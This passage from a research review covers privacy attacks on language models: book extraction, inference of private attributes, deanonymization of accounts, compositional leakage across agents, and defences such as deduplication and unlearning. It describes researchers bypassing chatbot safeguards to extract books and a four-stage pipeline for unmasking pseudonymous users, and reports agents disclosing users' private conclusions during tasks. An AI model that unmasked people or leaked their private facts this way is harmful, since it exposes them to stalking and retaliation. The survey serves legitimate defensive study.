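Models sold in 2025 still reproduced training text, at least when the text was famous. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening words of a book, asked for the rest, and measured how much of the book the models reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, neither of which refused the request. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, and then recovered 96% of the novel from Claude but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter.

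These figures come from the settings that worked best for each model, and the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorized. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text.

The results for books are weak evidence about whether attackers can extract ordinary people's details, because a best-selling novel is likely to appear in the training data far more often than a private person's telephone number. In the fine-tuning tests by Noor and colleagues, attackers almost never recovered a secret that appeared only once. The book results do show that a model can refuse to repeat a text it has memorized, so a failed extraction does not prove that the text is absent from the weights.

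Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, although companies routinely retire older models. When the 90 days ended, the attack still worked on some of the systems.

To show that a model memorized a text, researchers need a comparison text that it has certainly never seen. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a study of Meta's open Llama models, used a book published well after the cutoff date for Llama 3's training data. This comparison is imperfect because a new book can quote older text from the training data. The researchers would have preferred a public-domain novel that Meta had left out, but they did not know enough about the training data to identify one. Outsiders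 also lack this information when a chatbot gives someone's correct email address, so they cannot easily tell whether it memorized the address or guessed it.

### Inferring facts from someone's posts

An attacker can use a language model to infer private facts about a person from clues she has left in public, even if the model's training data contains nothing about her. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested this kind of attribute inference on comments by 520 Reddit users. They asked language models for each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a user complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model infers the city.

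The 85% figure overstates what the model adds, because some attributes have few possible values and a blind guess is often right. The answers used for scoring also came from people who had read the users' comments, so the test mainly covers facts that a careful human reader could infer. The main difference is that a model can make these inferences cheaply for huge numbers of people.

Staab and colleagues found that neither anonymizing the text nor the models' safety training did much to prevent these inferences. They also warned that a malicious chatbot could draw out personal details by asking seemingly harmless questions. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose a tool that alters users' text before they post it. They point out that providers cannot remove a model's ability to reason about such clues without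 making it less useful.

### Linking pseudonymous accounts

A list of attributes can narrow the search for a person without producing a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can then identify the person.

One study used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person from the summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for most of the rest. Its recall was 67% (the share of all users it named correctly), and its precision was 90% (the share of its answers that were right). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

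In two smaller groups from Reddit, the agent named 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for résumé feedback, with one wrong answer. The second group was probably harder to identify because many members wrote about software in general terms and didn't mention employers or projects.

All of these people had revealed their identities online. The researchers also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. It proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists who discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of these names correct, but had no list of true names to check against.

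For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues used a procedure with four stages:

1. A model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner.
2. A search finds the candidates with the most similar summaries. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
3. A model compares the closest candidates and picks the best match, if any.
4. Each match gets a confidence score, so that the attacker can discard doubtful ones.

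In one test, the attacker started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A random guess would be right about once in 89,000 attempts. The table compares recall for the full procedure, the embedding search alone, and an adaptation of a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
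|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Full procedure | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The Netflix attack is a weak baseline because it was designed for structured data and uses only 332 fixed attributes, such as employers and programming languages. The embedding search is a better baseline, and adding a model that reasons about the candidates increased recall tenfold at 99% precision.

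The results in the 99% precision column depend on very few errors. A recall of 45.1% means 445 correct matches, so at most four wrong matches are possible at that precision. A couple more mistakes can change the result considerably. In a separate analysis with 89,000 candidates, the paper reports a recall of 33.0% at the same precision.

In another test, the researchers split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two artificial accounts each, one with posts from the main film forum and one with posts from smaller forums. At 90% precision, the attack matched 8.5% of the pairs. A combination of films can be more distinctive than a single film, and the match rate rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both halves to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

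The attack worked much better on users' full comment histories. The researchers split each history into two periods with a year between them. With 10,000 candidates, they matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

### Would it work on people who hide?

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly may share more than those who want to stay anonymous. Two halves of one account may also resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. They accept that recall could therefore be lower in practice, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same. Even then, precision would fall along with recall. If the agent in the first test had still made 25 wrong guesses but only a tenth as many correct ones, fewer than half of its answers would have been right.

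The Hacker News pages that linked to LinkedIn were public, so an agent could have found the answer on the original page. The models may also have seen such pages in training. The researchers do not think memorization fully explains the results, because the attack improved when they let the models reason for longer.

Attackers also rarely know whether the person they are looking for is among the candidates. If π is the share of accounts that have a match, then

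precision = π · T / (π · T + π · F + (1 − π) · A)

Here T is the share of matchable accounts that get the right match, F is the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong one, and A is the share of unmatchable accounts that are given a match. Lermen and colleagues estimated these rates for simpler versions of their attack and concluded that, at 90% precision, recall stays at 9% or more even if only one account in 10,000 has a match.

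Their data cannot support this conclusion. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the attack would find nine. To keep precision at 90%, it could make only one mistake, including on the 999,900 accounts without a match. The test had only about 5,000 such accounts, so the estimate requires that none of them received a match. Even zero errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%. At that rate, the attack would produce about 600 false matches among the million accounts, and its precision would be about 1.5%.

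The study is therefore stronger evidence about an attacker who has good reason to think the target is among the candidates, such as a stalker who knows that someone posts on a certain forum. It does not show that anyone could reliably identify users across a whole platform where few of them have a counterpart that can be found.

Other kinds of text may also be safer than years of forum posts. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) reports on a study of clinical documents and concludes that replacing identifying details has become "very safe" with a large enough set of detection programs. A hospital letter may contain fewer clues that an outsider can match to public pages.

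### Naming an author from one text

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested an attack in which a model has to name the author of a single text from what it learned in training. The model has no web search, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing.

The largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Who wrote each review was never public, so the models could not have memorized it. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 48.8%. The weakest of the five models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was right for 5.4%. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

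Fable also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. It was right for 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but for only 2% of comments by people with none.

Fable correctly named the reviewer for about 21% of all 1,559 recent public peer reviews. The abstract's figure of 39% excludes reviews that a detection program classified as AI-generated, about half of the total. Fable named reviewers 80% of the time when they cited their own work, which is an obvious clue, and 17% of the time when they did not.

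A model can sometimes guess a paper's author from its topic alone. To measure this baseline, the researchers gave Opus a few keywords about each of 34 new papers and asked it to name two people in the field. At least one of the two was an author in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% when Opus was given the title and abstract instead of keywords. When it was given the full text and asked for the author, it was right for 76% of the papers. Much of the success on papers therefore comes from knowledge of the field, although the full text also helps.

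In this study, an attacker could often tell which guesses were right, a question the studies of fine-tuned models had left open. When Fable rated its confidence at 25% or higher, its answer was correct 87% of the time.

Repeating the question helps less here than in extraction. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable named the right writer every time for 25% of the comments and was wrong every time for 63%. Even an attacker who could always spot the right answer among the five would identify the writer of only 37% of the comments, compared with about 30% from a single run. Repetition can still help an attacker decide which answers to trust. Fable gave the same name in all five runs for 33% of the comments, and about three quarters of those names were correct.

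The providers' safeguards rarely intervened, and their effect depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the developer interface. A test of one product therefore may not show how the same model behaves in another. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication.

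### Why private training does not prevent inference

If an attacker pastes the schoolteacher's posts into a chatbot, differential privacy in training does not protect her diagnosis, because even a model trained without any data about her could infer the diagnosis from the posts.

When an agent finds the posts by searching the web, or compares two accounts as in the study by Lermen and colleagues, the private facts are also in the text the model reads, and the model supplies only the inference. Differential privacy could interfere by making the model less capable, but the attacker could then use a different model.

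Naming an author from a single text is a partial exception, because the model must have learned something about the author in training. Desai and colleagues asked Fable to rate how well it knew each conference reviewer. It identified the author of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar, and of none by people it rated as unknown. A strict differential privacy guarantee covering everything a person wrote would force the model to treat that person almost like someone whose writing it had never seen, which suggests that the guarantee could help, although the study did not test it.

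VaultGemma protects each sequence of text separately, which would guarantee almost nothing to someone who has written hundreds of comments. A guarantee that covers everything a person writes still doesn't cover a colleague's description of that person's research.

### Evidence of real-world harm

Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could unmask dissidents and that criminals could use linked accounts for personalized scams. Desai and colleagues worry that researchers could retaliate against reviewers who rejected their papers. None of the extraction or inference studies described here traces a crime or injury to a real attack.

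The researchers themselves have recovered details about real people, including the contact details in GPT-2's outputs and the names of the nine scientists, which Lermen and colleagues did not publish. A German court has also ruled on extraction, but in a copyright case. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it found that both a model's memorized copy of a work and the text extracted from it can be infringing. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

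A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that attacks are rare. Someone whose anonymous account has been exposed usually cannot tell whether the attacker used a language model, a search engine or a tip from an acquaintance. Providers can look for misuse in their records, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would catch most attacks, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarize, search or rank text. If the attacker runs an open model on their own computer, no provider has a record of the requests.

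## Simulations in which harmless answers are combined

The pieces of a private fact may be spread across a company's files, each accessible through a different AI agent, with no single file containing the whole fact. Researchers study how such facts leak, known as compositional leakage, in simulations with invented people and companies. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* calls the leak composition if an attacker needs two or more replies to deduce the fact, and inference if one is enough.

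### The mosaic effect

Some of these studies call the danger the "mosaic effect" and cite David Pozen's 2005 article in the Yale Law Journal, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. According to the theory, pieces of information that have little value alone can become valuable when combined. Pozen gave the first detailed account, but the idea is older. In a 1980 case about CIA records, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, said that a piece of intelligence, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, may help someone place other pieces even if it is unimportant by itself.

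A 1982 Justice Department newsletter describes a district court ruling that applied the argument to medical privacy. The court held that the Navy did not have to release the total quantities of prescription drugs dispensed by the office of Congress's physician, even though the lists named no patients. It reasoned that someone who knew what the drugs were for could learn intimate details of the patients' care. An appeal was pending at the time.

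US agencies have used the mosaic theory to refuse requests for records. Pozen considers the theory essentially valid, but argues that agencies use it to make claims nobody can falsify and that judges should examine those claims more closely. Outsiders cannot easily prove that a document would not complete somebody's mosaic. In a simulation, the designers know every piece and can check whether an attacker combines them.

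### Three tables and one customer

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested an attacker who questions several agents, each of which holds a different table. In simplified form, and with a made-up customer number, their main example looks like this:

| Agent's table | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer names | 123 is John |
| Purchases | 123 bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit |
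| Insurance claims | 123 has no diagnosed heart condition |

The attacker joins the rows by customer number and concludes that John is checking himself for an undiagnosed heart problem. This conclusion is a guess, since John may have bought the products for his father, but an employer might still act on it.

The researchers generated 119 scenarios, each pairing a sensitive conclusion with a harmless one. Legitimate tasks, such as finding redundant insurance claims, also require several tables, so an agent cannot simply refuse every question that is part of a series.

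In one scenario, the attacker tries to find out who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. It already has a list of employee numbers and flights. It asks one agent for payment methods, another for names and departments, and a third for approvals. The answers identify Jane Smith in marketing, who used a company voucher with the approval of "Manager B".

The attacking model, Qwen3 32B, receives a correct plan for each scenario, so no attack fails because of poor planning. Patil and colleagues say the results therefore approximate an upper bound on leakage. This is true only of the planning, because a stronger model might reword a question after a refusal or find another way to get the same fact.

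### Guessing the asker's aim

Patil and colleagues developed two defences. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent considers the asker's past questions, estimates what the asker already knows, and refuses to answer if the asker seems to be collecting all or most parts of a sensitive combination. In the collaborative defence, the agents share a log of the asker's questions and their own answers, but not their tables, and vote on each new question, which a single vote can block.

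The table shows two percentages for each defending model. The first is the share of sensitive scenarios that the researchers count as blocked, meaning the attacker completely failed to reach the conclusion. The second is the share of legitimate tasks that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3 32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
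| With a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| With the list and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Reasoning about the asker's aims | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Several votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Shared vote among agents | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With plain reasoning, Qwen and Gemini gave no measurable protection. The attacker failed in 31.1% of Qwen's sensitive scenarios, but 31.1% of the legitimate tasks failed too. For Gemini, both figures were 34.1%. The attacker's failures may therefore have come from ordinary mistakes rather than refusals. The blocking rate of about 39% that the paper's abstract gives for plain reasoning comes from Gemini when it also had the list and the past questions.

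Reasoning about the asker's aims raised the blocking rate to between 89% and 97%. It also cut the success rate on legitimate tasks by about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 13 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5. Shared voting blocked 86% to 90%, and slightly more legitimate tasks succeeded than with plain reasoning.

Patil and colleagues credit the shared vote's better balance to the agents' varied judgements. But if a single vote can block an answer, adding voters should lead to more refusals, and the shared vote apparently led to fewer refusals than a single agent reasoning about the asker's aims. The improvement may instead come from the shared log, or from the voting instructions, which let an agent suggest a vague answer as a compromise. The log also creates a new risk because it stores together the answers that the system is trying to keep apart.

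GPT-5 blocked 92% of attacks and completed 64% of legitimate tasks without either of the elaborate defences, using only the list and the past questions. The same information did not help Qwen.

Small differences between rows mean little. Some of the percentages cannot come from all 119 scenarios, since 97.1% of 119 is about 115.5, which is not a whole number. Qwen's two figures for one agent voting several times would fit a total of 68 scenarios.

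For every defence except plain reasoning, the researchers also told the agents which combinations to protect. A real company might not have such a list. Someone there would have to write it, and any combination they failed to foresee would stay unprotected. The defences that use past questions also have to recognize who is asking. If two colleagues each asked half of the questions, neither one's history would look suspicious.

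### An assistant that combines the pieces itself

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with no attacker. A user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report for their manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge in the bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It then writes in the report that the user may be looking for another job.

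The researchers generated 1,000 cases of this kind. Each gives the assistant six tools, and the task requires two to five of them. Every required tool returns both information needed for the task and a fragment of a private fact. The fact can be inferred from the fragments together, but not from any single result. Because the assistant has to read all the fragments to complete the task, it can protect the user only by leaving the private fact out of its answer.

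Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the private conclusion in 88.6% of cases. GPT-5.4 disclosed it least often (86.4%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro most often (90.6%). The average rate was 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results and 93.4% when it depended on five. The rate may be higher with five because the task makes the assistant collect every result, so additional results give it more evidence. By contrast, an attacker who has to obtain five answers has more chances to fail than one who needs two.

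Letting four of the models reason before they answered reduced disclosure from 89.4% to 81.4%. Instructions to protect privacy lowered it to 69.8% at best, and only when the models also reasoned. The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B on examples of safe answers and on comparisons between safe and flawed ones. On a separate set of 500 cases, disclosure fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, and the model completed almost as many tasks as before.

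The test counts any final answer that states or clearly implies the conclusion as a leak, no matter who reads it. In the expense report, the manager learns something private, but an answer that only the user sees reveals nothing to an outsider. It can also be hard to separate doing the task from disclosing the conclusion. In one case, the assistant had to check whether an anonymized record matched an identity file. GPT-5.4 confirmed the match, while Qwen3 32B added that the record contained a marker for custody and court outcomes, which counted as a leak. Human reviewers agreed with the automated scoring about 90% of the time, so scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain such high rates.

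### Web searches that expose private documents

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied what a company's research agent reveals to outsiders. The agent reads private documents and searches the web. The attacker sees only the web searches, in order, as a search provider or the maker of a browser extension might.

In one example, the agent works for an invented business called Lee's Market. It searches the web twice for the company's traffic growth in 2020, then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document. The next question is when Instagram's share of some content was also 15%, so the agent searches for that figure. The company's growth does not appear as such in any of the searches, but an observer can guess that 15% was the answer to the earlier question.

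The benchmark has 1,001 tasks about three invented companies. Each task is a chain of questions in which the agent needs one answer to understand a later question. The researchers designed the chains to elicit leaks from agents. They kept a question that linked two documents only if at least one of a model's trial searches for it included the linking detail. The results therefore do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use.

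Another model, StepFun 3.5 Flash, played the observer. A task counted as a leak if the observer gave an at least partly correct answer to a question about the private documents, or made an at least partly correct claim about them without seeing the question. The table shows the share of tasks that leaked, with and without an instruction to keep private information out of searches. It also shows the share of tasks in which the observer made a fully correct claim without seeing the question.

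| Model | Tasks solved | Any leak | Fully correct claim | Any leak with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.6% | 9.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| StepFun 3.5 Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 14.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.7% | 34.0% | 11.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 10.4% | 27.2% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 3.3% | 17.9% |

Gemma solved the most tasks and leaked the least, so an agent can do this work without revealing much. Chroma Context-1 also leaked relatively little, but it solved few tasks. The instruction helped Gemma a great deal but did not help StepFun. Across the models, it mainly reduced the number of web searches and did not change their wording.

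### Training an agent to search discreetly

Gurung and colleagues then trained Qwen3 4B with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards useful actions so that the model takes them more often. When they rewarded only progress on the task, the model solved more tasks but also leaked more. It made nearly twice as many searches, which gave the observer more information.

To discourage leaks, the researchers trained a classifier that reads a list of searches and estimates the probability P that they reveal something private. Each time the agent sends a new batch of searches, the training program calculates two costs:

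- direct cost = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)
- mosaic cost = max(0, P(earlier and new batches) − max(P(earlier batches), 0.5))

The training method subtracts the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost from the agent's reward. Suppose the classifier gives the new batch a probability of 0.3, the earlier batches 0.55, and all of them together 0.9. The direct cost is zero because the new batch looks harmless alone, but the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35. If the batch finds the document the agent needs, which earns 1.25 points, the reward falls to 0.90. A more discreet search that finds the same document earns the full 1.25, so training gradually favours it.

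| Training of Qwen3 4B | Tasks solved | Any leak | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Reward for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Reward for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

The model trained for privacy searched more often than the original, but its searches revealed less. The share of searches that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. The researchers tested the model on a company absent from the training tasks, so it had not just learned to avoid one name.

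Both penalties mattered. The share of tasks that leaked was 15.1% when the researchers applied only the direct penalty and 14.5% when they penalized only the additional leakage from combining batches.

The leak rates depend on the observer. StepFun had also labelled the classifier's training data, so the researchers repeated the evaluation on 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as observer and judge. Claude found leaks in 52.0% of tasks before training, 75.7% after training for the task alone, and 14.3% after privacy training. After privacy training, it could still infer what the agent was researching in about three quarters of the tasks. The training therefore protects facts in the documents much better than it hides the company's interests.

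A simple filter that stripped each web search of the company's name and other named items the agent had seen in private documents also worked well. For the untrained model, it cut leaks from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing the number of tasks solved. Combined with privacy training, it cut them to 2.0%. A stricter filter, which removed every named item, brought the rate to 1.1% but made the agent less successful. An observer left with almost no useful evidence by the stricter filter was rarely right, which suggests that lucky guesses explain little of the leakage in the other tests.

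Results for two other small models were broadly similar, except that privacy training raised Gemma 3 4B's leak rate from 0.7% to 3.7% of tasks. The model had originally leaked so little because it hardly used the web and solved few tasks. Training also raised its success rate from 7.4% to 18.9%.

### Messages between agents

Private facts can also leak before a system gives its final answer. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models in 1,000 scenarios in which one agent coordinates others, and examined the agents' messages and shared memory as well as their final answers. Checking only the final answers would have missed most of the violations. The shared log in Patil and colleagues' collaborative defence would also need to be checked for leaks.

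*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies agents that work in a chain, each using the previous one's output. It formally defines compositional leakage as how much the final output reveals about the private information of all the agents together. An agent at the end of the chain may never see the first agent's files, but its output can still depend on them through the messages in between. The definition leaves out what someone could learn by reading those messages, where *AgentLeak* found much of the leakage.

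### What invented data leave out

Qiao and colleagues caution that their cases cannot show how often such leaks happen in real use. The same is true of the other simulations, and real data could make the attacks either harder or easier. In Patil and colleagues' tables, each customer has the same ID number throughout the company. Real records contain misspelled names and missing entries, which make them harder to join. They also store the same information in more than one place, so an attacker who cannot get John's purchases from the sales agent might find the receipt in an email.

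Invented people also make it hard to set a realistic baseline. Nobody can know anything about John except what the designers put in the tables, whereas a colleague of a real John may already suspect that he is worried about his heart. Some of that colleague's success would therefore not count as leakage from the agents. But outside knowledge can also fill a gap in what the agents reveal, which reduces the number of answers an attacker needs.

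### Comparison with a privacy budget

A database with differential privacy limits cumulative disclosure by adding up the ε of every answer and giving no new answers once the total reaches its privacy budget. Nobody needs to list the dangerous combinations, and an attacker gains nothing by opening several accounts, because all users share one budget.

The agents in these simulations have no such limit, and their protection depends on a model's judgement. The mosaic cost in Gurung and colleagues' training comes closest to a running total, because it estimates how much each batch of searches adds to earlier ones. But the classifier behind it missed about a quarter of the leaking search lists in a test, and the cost covers only the searches for the current question and the one before it. It also applies only during training, so there is no running total once the agent is in use.

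A privacy budget could not simply replace these defences, because many of the agents' tasks require exact facts about individuals. Suppose an agent has to give the name for a customer number, and 1,000 names are equally likely. Differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0 would allow it to give the right name at most 0.27% of the time. A budget therefore suits an assistant that reports how many patients have a disease, but not one that looks up a patient's next appointment.

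Patil and colleagues tell their defending agents that an asker may have some parts of a sensitive combination but not all of them. For exact lookups, ordinary software could enforce this rule by logging which columns each asker has received and withholding any column that would complete a combination. On tables as tidy as the ones they used, it could avoid the errors of judgement that the models made. It would still need the list of combinations, a way to recognize askers who work together, and a reliable way to tell which columns a free-text answer reveals.

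## Tests of other defences

Software that withholds database columns acts when someone asks a question. A developer can also act earlier, by changing the model's training text. One common change is to delete repeated text.

### Removing duplicates

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) report that models generate a sequence that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. Methods for detecting memorized text did little better than chance on sequences without duplicates, and models trained on deduplicated data were considerably harder to attack. Similarly, in fine-tuning tests by Noor and colleagues, attackers almost never recovered a secret that appeared only once.

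Deleting only exact copies leaves much of the memorization in place. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that a near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much memorization as an exact copy. Developers therefore also look for near-duplicates. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses a typical method, which breaks each text into overlapping runs of five tokens. It then divides the number of runs two texts share by the number of distinct runs in the two texts combined. If the result is at least 0.8, the texts count as near-duplicates.

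Two notes of 100 tokens have 96 runs each. If they differ in one token near the middle, they share 91 runs out of 101, or 0.90, and the software deletes one of them. If they differ in three tokens that are far apart, they share 81 out of 111, or 0.73, and the software keeps both. Two notes about different visits by the schoolteacher might share only a 12-token sentence with her diagnosis, which is 8 runs out of 184, or 0.04. Her diagnosis can therefore stay in all ten of her notes after deduplication.

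Near-duplicates are also hard to remove from very large collections that keep growing, according to *FOLD* (2026). Evaluators have to look for near-duplicates too, or they may treat a text as unseen when the model has learned a slightly different version. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts near-duplicates as part of the training data for this reason.

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, duplicates accounted for most memorization, but some memorization remained after the researchers removed them. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), an early paper in favour of deduplication, warns that it is not enough to protect bank passwords and medical records, which should never be in training data.

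### Scrubbing names and numbers

Scrubbing software replaces the names, places, dates and numbers in a text with labelled placeholders. The teacher's note might become "[NAME], a 52-year-old schoolteacher from [PLACE]", followed by her diagnosis.

If scrubbed documents are safe to publish, a model trained only on them is also safe, because everything it contains comes from the scrubbed text. Maier's favourable assessment of replacing identifying details in clinical documents is therefore relevant to training. The experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues also suggests that scrubbing helps, since their attacker needed identifying details such as the patient's name. However, they left the names in the training data, so they did not test scrubbing itself.

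If software that removes names from training data catches 99% of mentions, and its misses are independent, a name mentioned 30 times has a 26% chance of being left in at least once. A single remaining mention is a fairly small risk, because models rarely reveal text they have seen only once. The risk is greater when misses are not independent, because software that doesn't recognize an unusual surname may leave every mention of it in the data.

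Many secrets are not names or numbers. For a company's code, Ganesh and colleagues suggest tracing secrets through the structure of the codebase, for example by marking every file that imports a secret library or that members of a sensitive project have edited. They did not test this, partly because researchers cannot publish datasets that contain real secrets. Clinical notes have no comparable record showing which notes repeat the same fact.

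### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The exact method is to retrain the model without that data, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. One of them, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update on the unwanted text to make the model less likely to produce it.

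Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a little further training can restore what approximate unlearning methods seem to remove. In one test, they made a small model unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors. They then fine-tuned it on some of the same material, leaving out everything that mentioned the book titles they were trying to recover. After light unlearning, the model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

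A similar test recovered the name "Hermione Granger" from text about other Harry Potter characters. This result is weaker evidence about private facts, since a model could have learned such a famous name from many other sources.

Hu and colleagues explain the effect with an experiment on lists of common first names. They repeated the pair "Anthony Mark" in the lists, trained a model on them, and made it unlearn the pair until the model never produced it. Then they retrained the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often the retrained model produced the full pair for different numbers of copies in the original data.

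| Retraining steps | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies | 7 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made both names less probable but had not broken the link between them, so restoring "Anthony" also restored "Mark". The link was strong only if the pair had appeared several times, which suggests that deduplicating the training data would make later unlearning more reliable.

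Retraining a model on text about other subjects can restore information it had unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that shared sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. In a stricter test cited by *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), researchers unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them, and measure how many of the others return. With leading unlearning methods, more than 88% of the others return. The paper proposes a method that is more resistant to relearning.

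These attacks require the model's weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune it, but an attacker without either can simply ask more often. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, criticize the usual tests for checking only the model's most likely answer. Suppose 4 of 200 sampled answers reveal a forgotten fact. The chance that 64 answers picked at random from the 200 include at least one of the four is

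1 − (136 · 135 · 134 · 133) / (200 · 199 · 198 · 197) ≈ 79%

Almost all the methods tested leaked more as the number of samples grew, but some of this apparent leakage is guessing. For example, one question was which bus route would replace route 666. The answer is 669, and even a model retrained without the article gave it within 64 attempts.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a defence that repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing ones to the material to be unlearned. In tests on the invented authors, the resulting model leaked almost nothing in 128 samples.

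*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) finds that, after unlearning, facts missing from a model's answers to single questions often return when the user asks it to correct itself or continues the dialogue. Stronger unlearning reduced this but made the model's behaviour more rigid, and the researchers do not think it removed the knowledge.

### Comparing the models before and after deletion

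Exact unlearning removes the data from the new model, but it creates two versions that an attacker can compare, like the employer with two lupus counts. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, score each possible next token by

log q = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities before and after deletion, and w sets how much the difference counts. Suppose deleting the teacher's note lowers the probability of the nerve disease from 6% to 0.1% and raises that of high blood pressure from 30% to 31%. With w = 2, q is p_old²/p_new, which is 3.6 for the nerve disease and 0.29 for high blood pressure. The old model alone ranks high blood pressure first, but the comparison ranks the nerve disease first. To avoid nonsense, the attack ignores tokens that the old model considered extremely unlikely.

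The researchers gave the attacker the first half of each deleted text and counted exact completions of the rest. The table shows the results on MUSE, a standard collection for testing unlearning.

| Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

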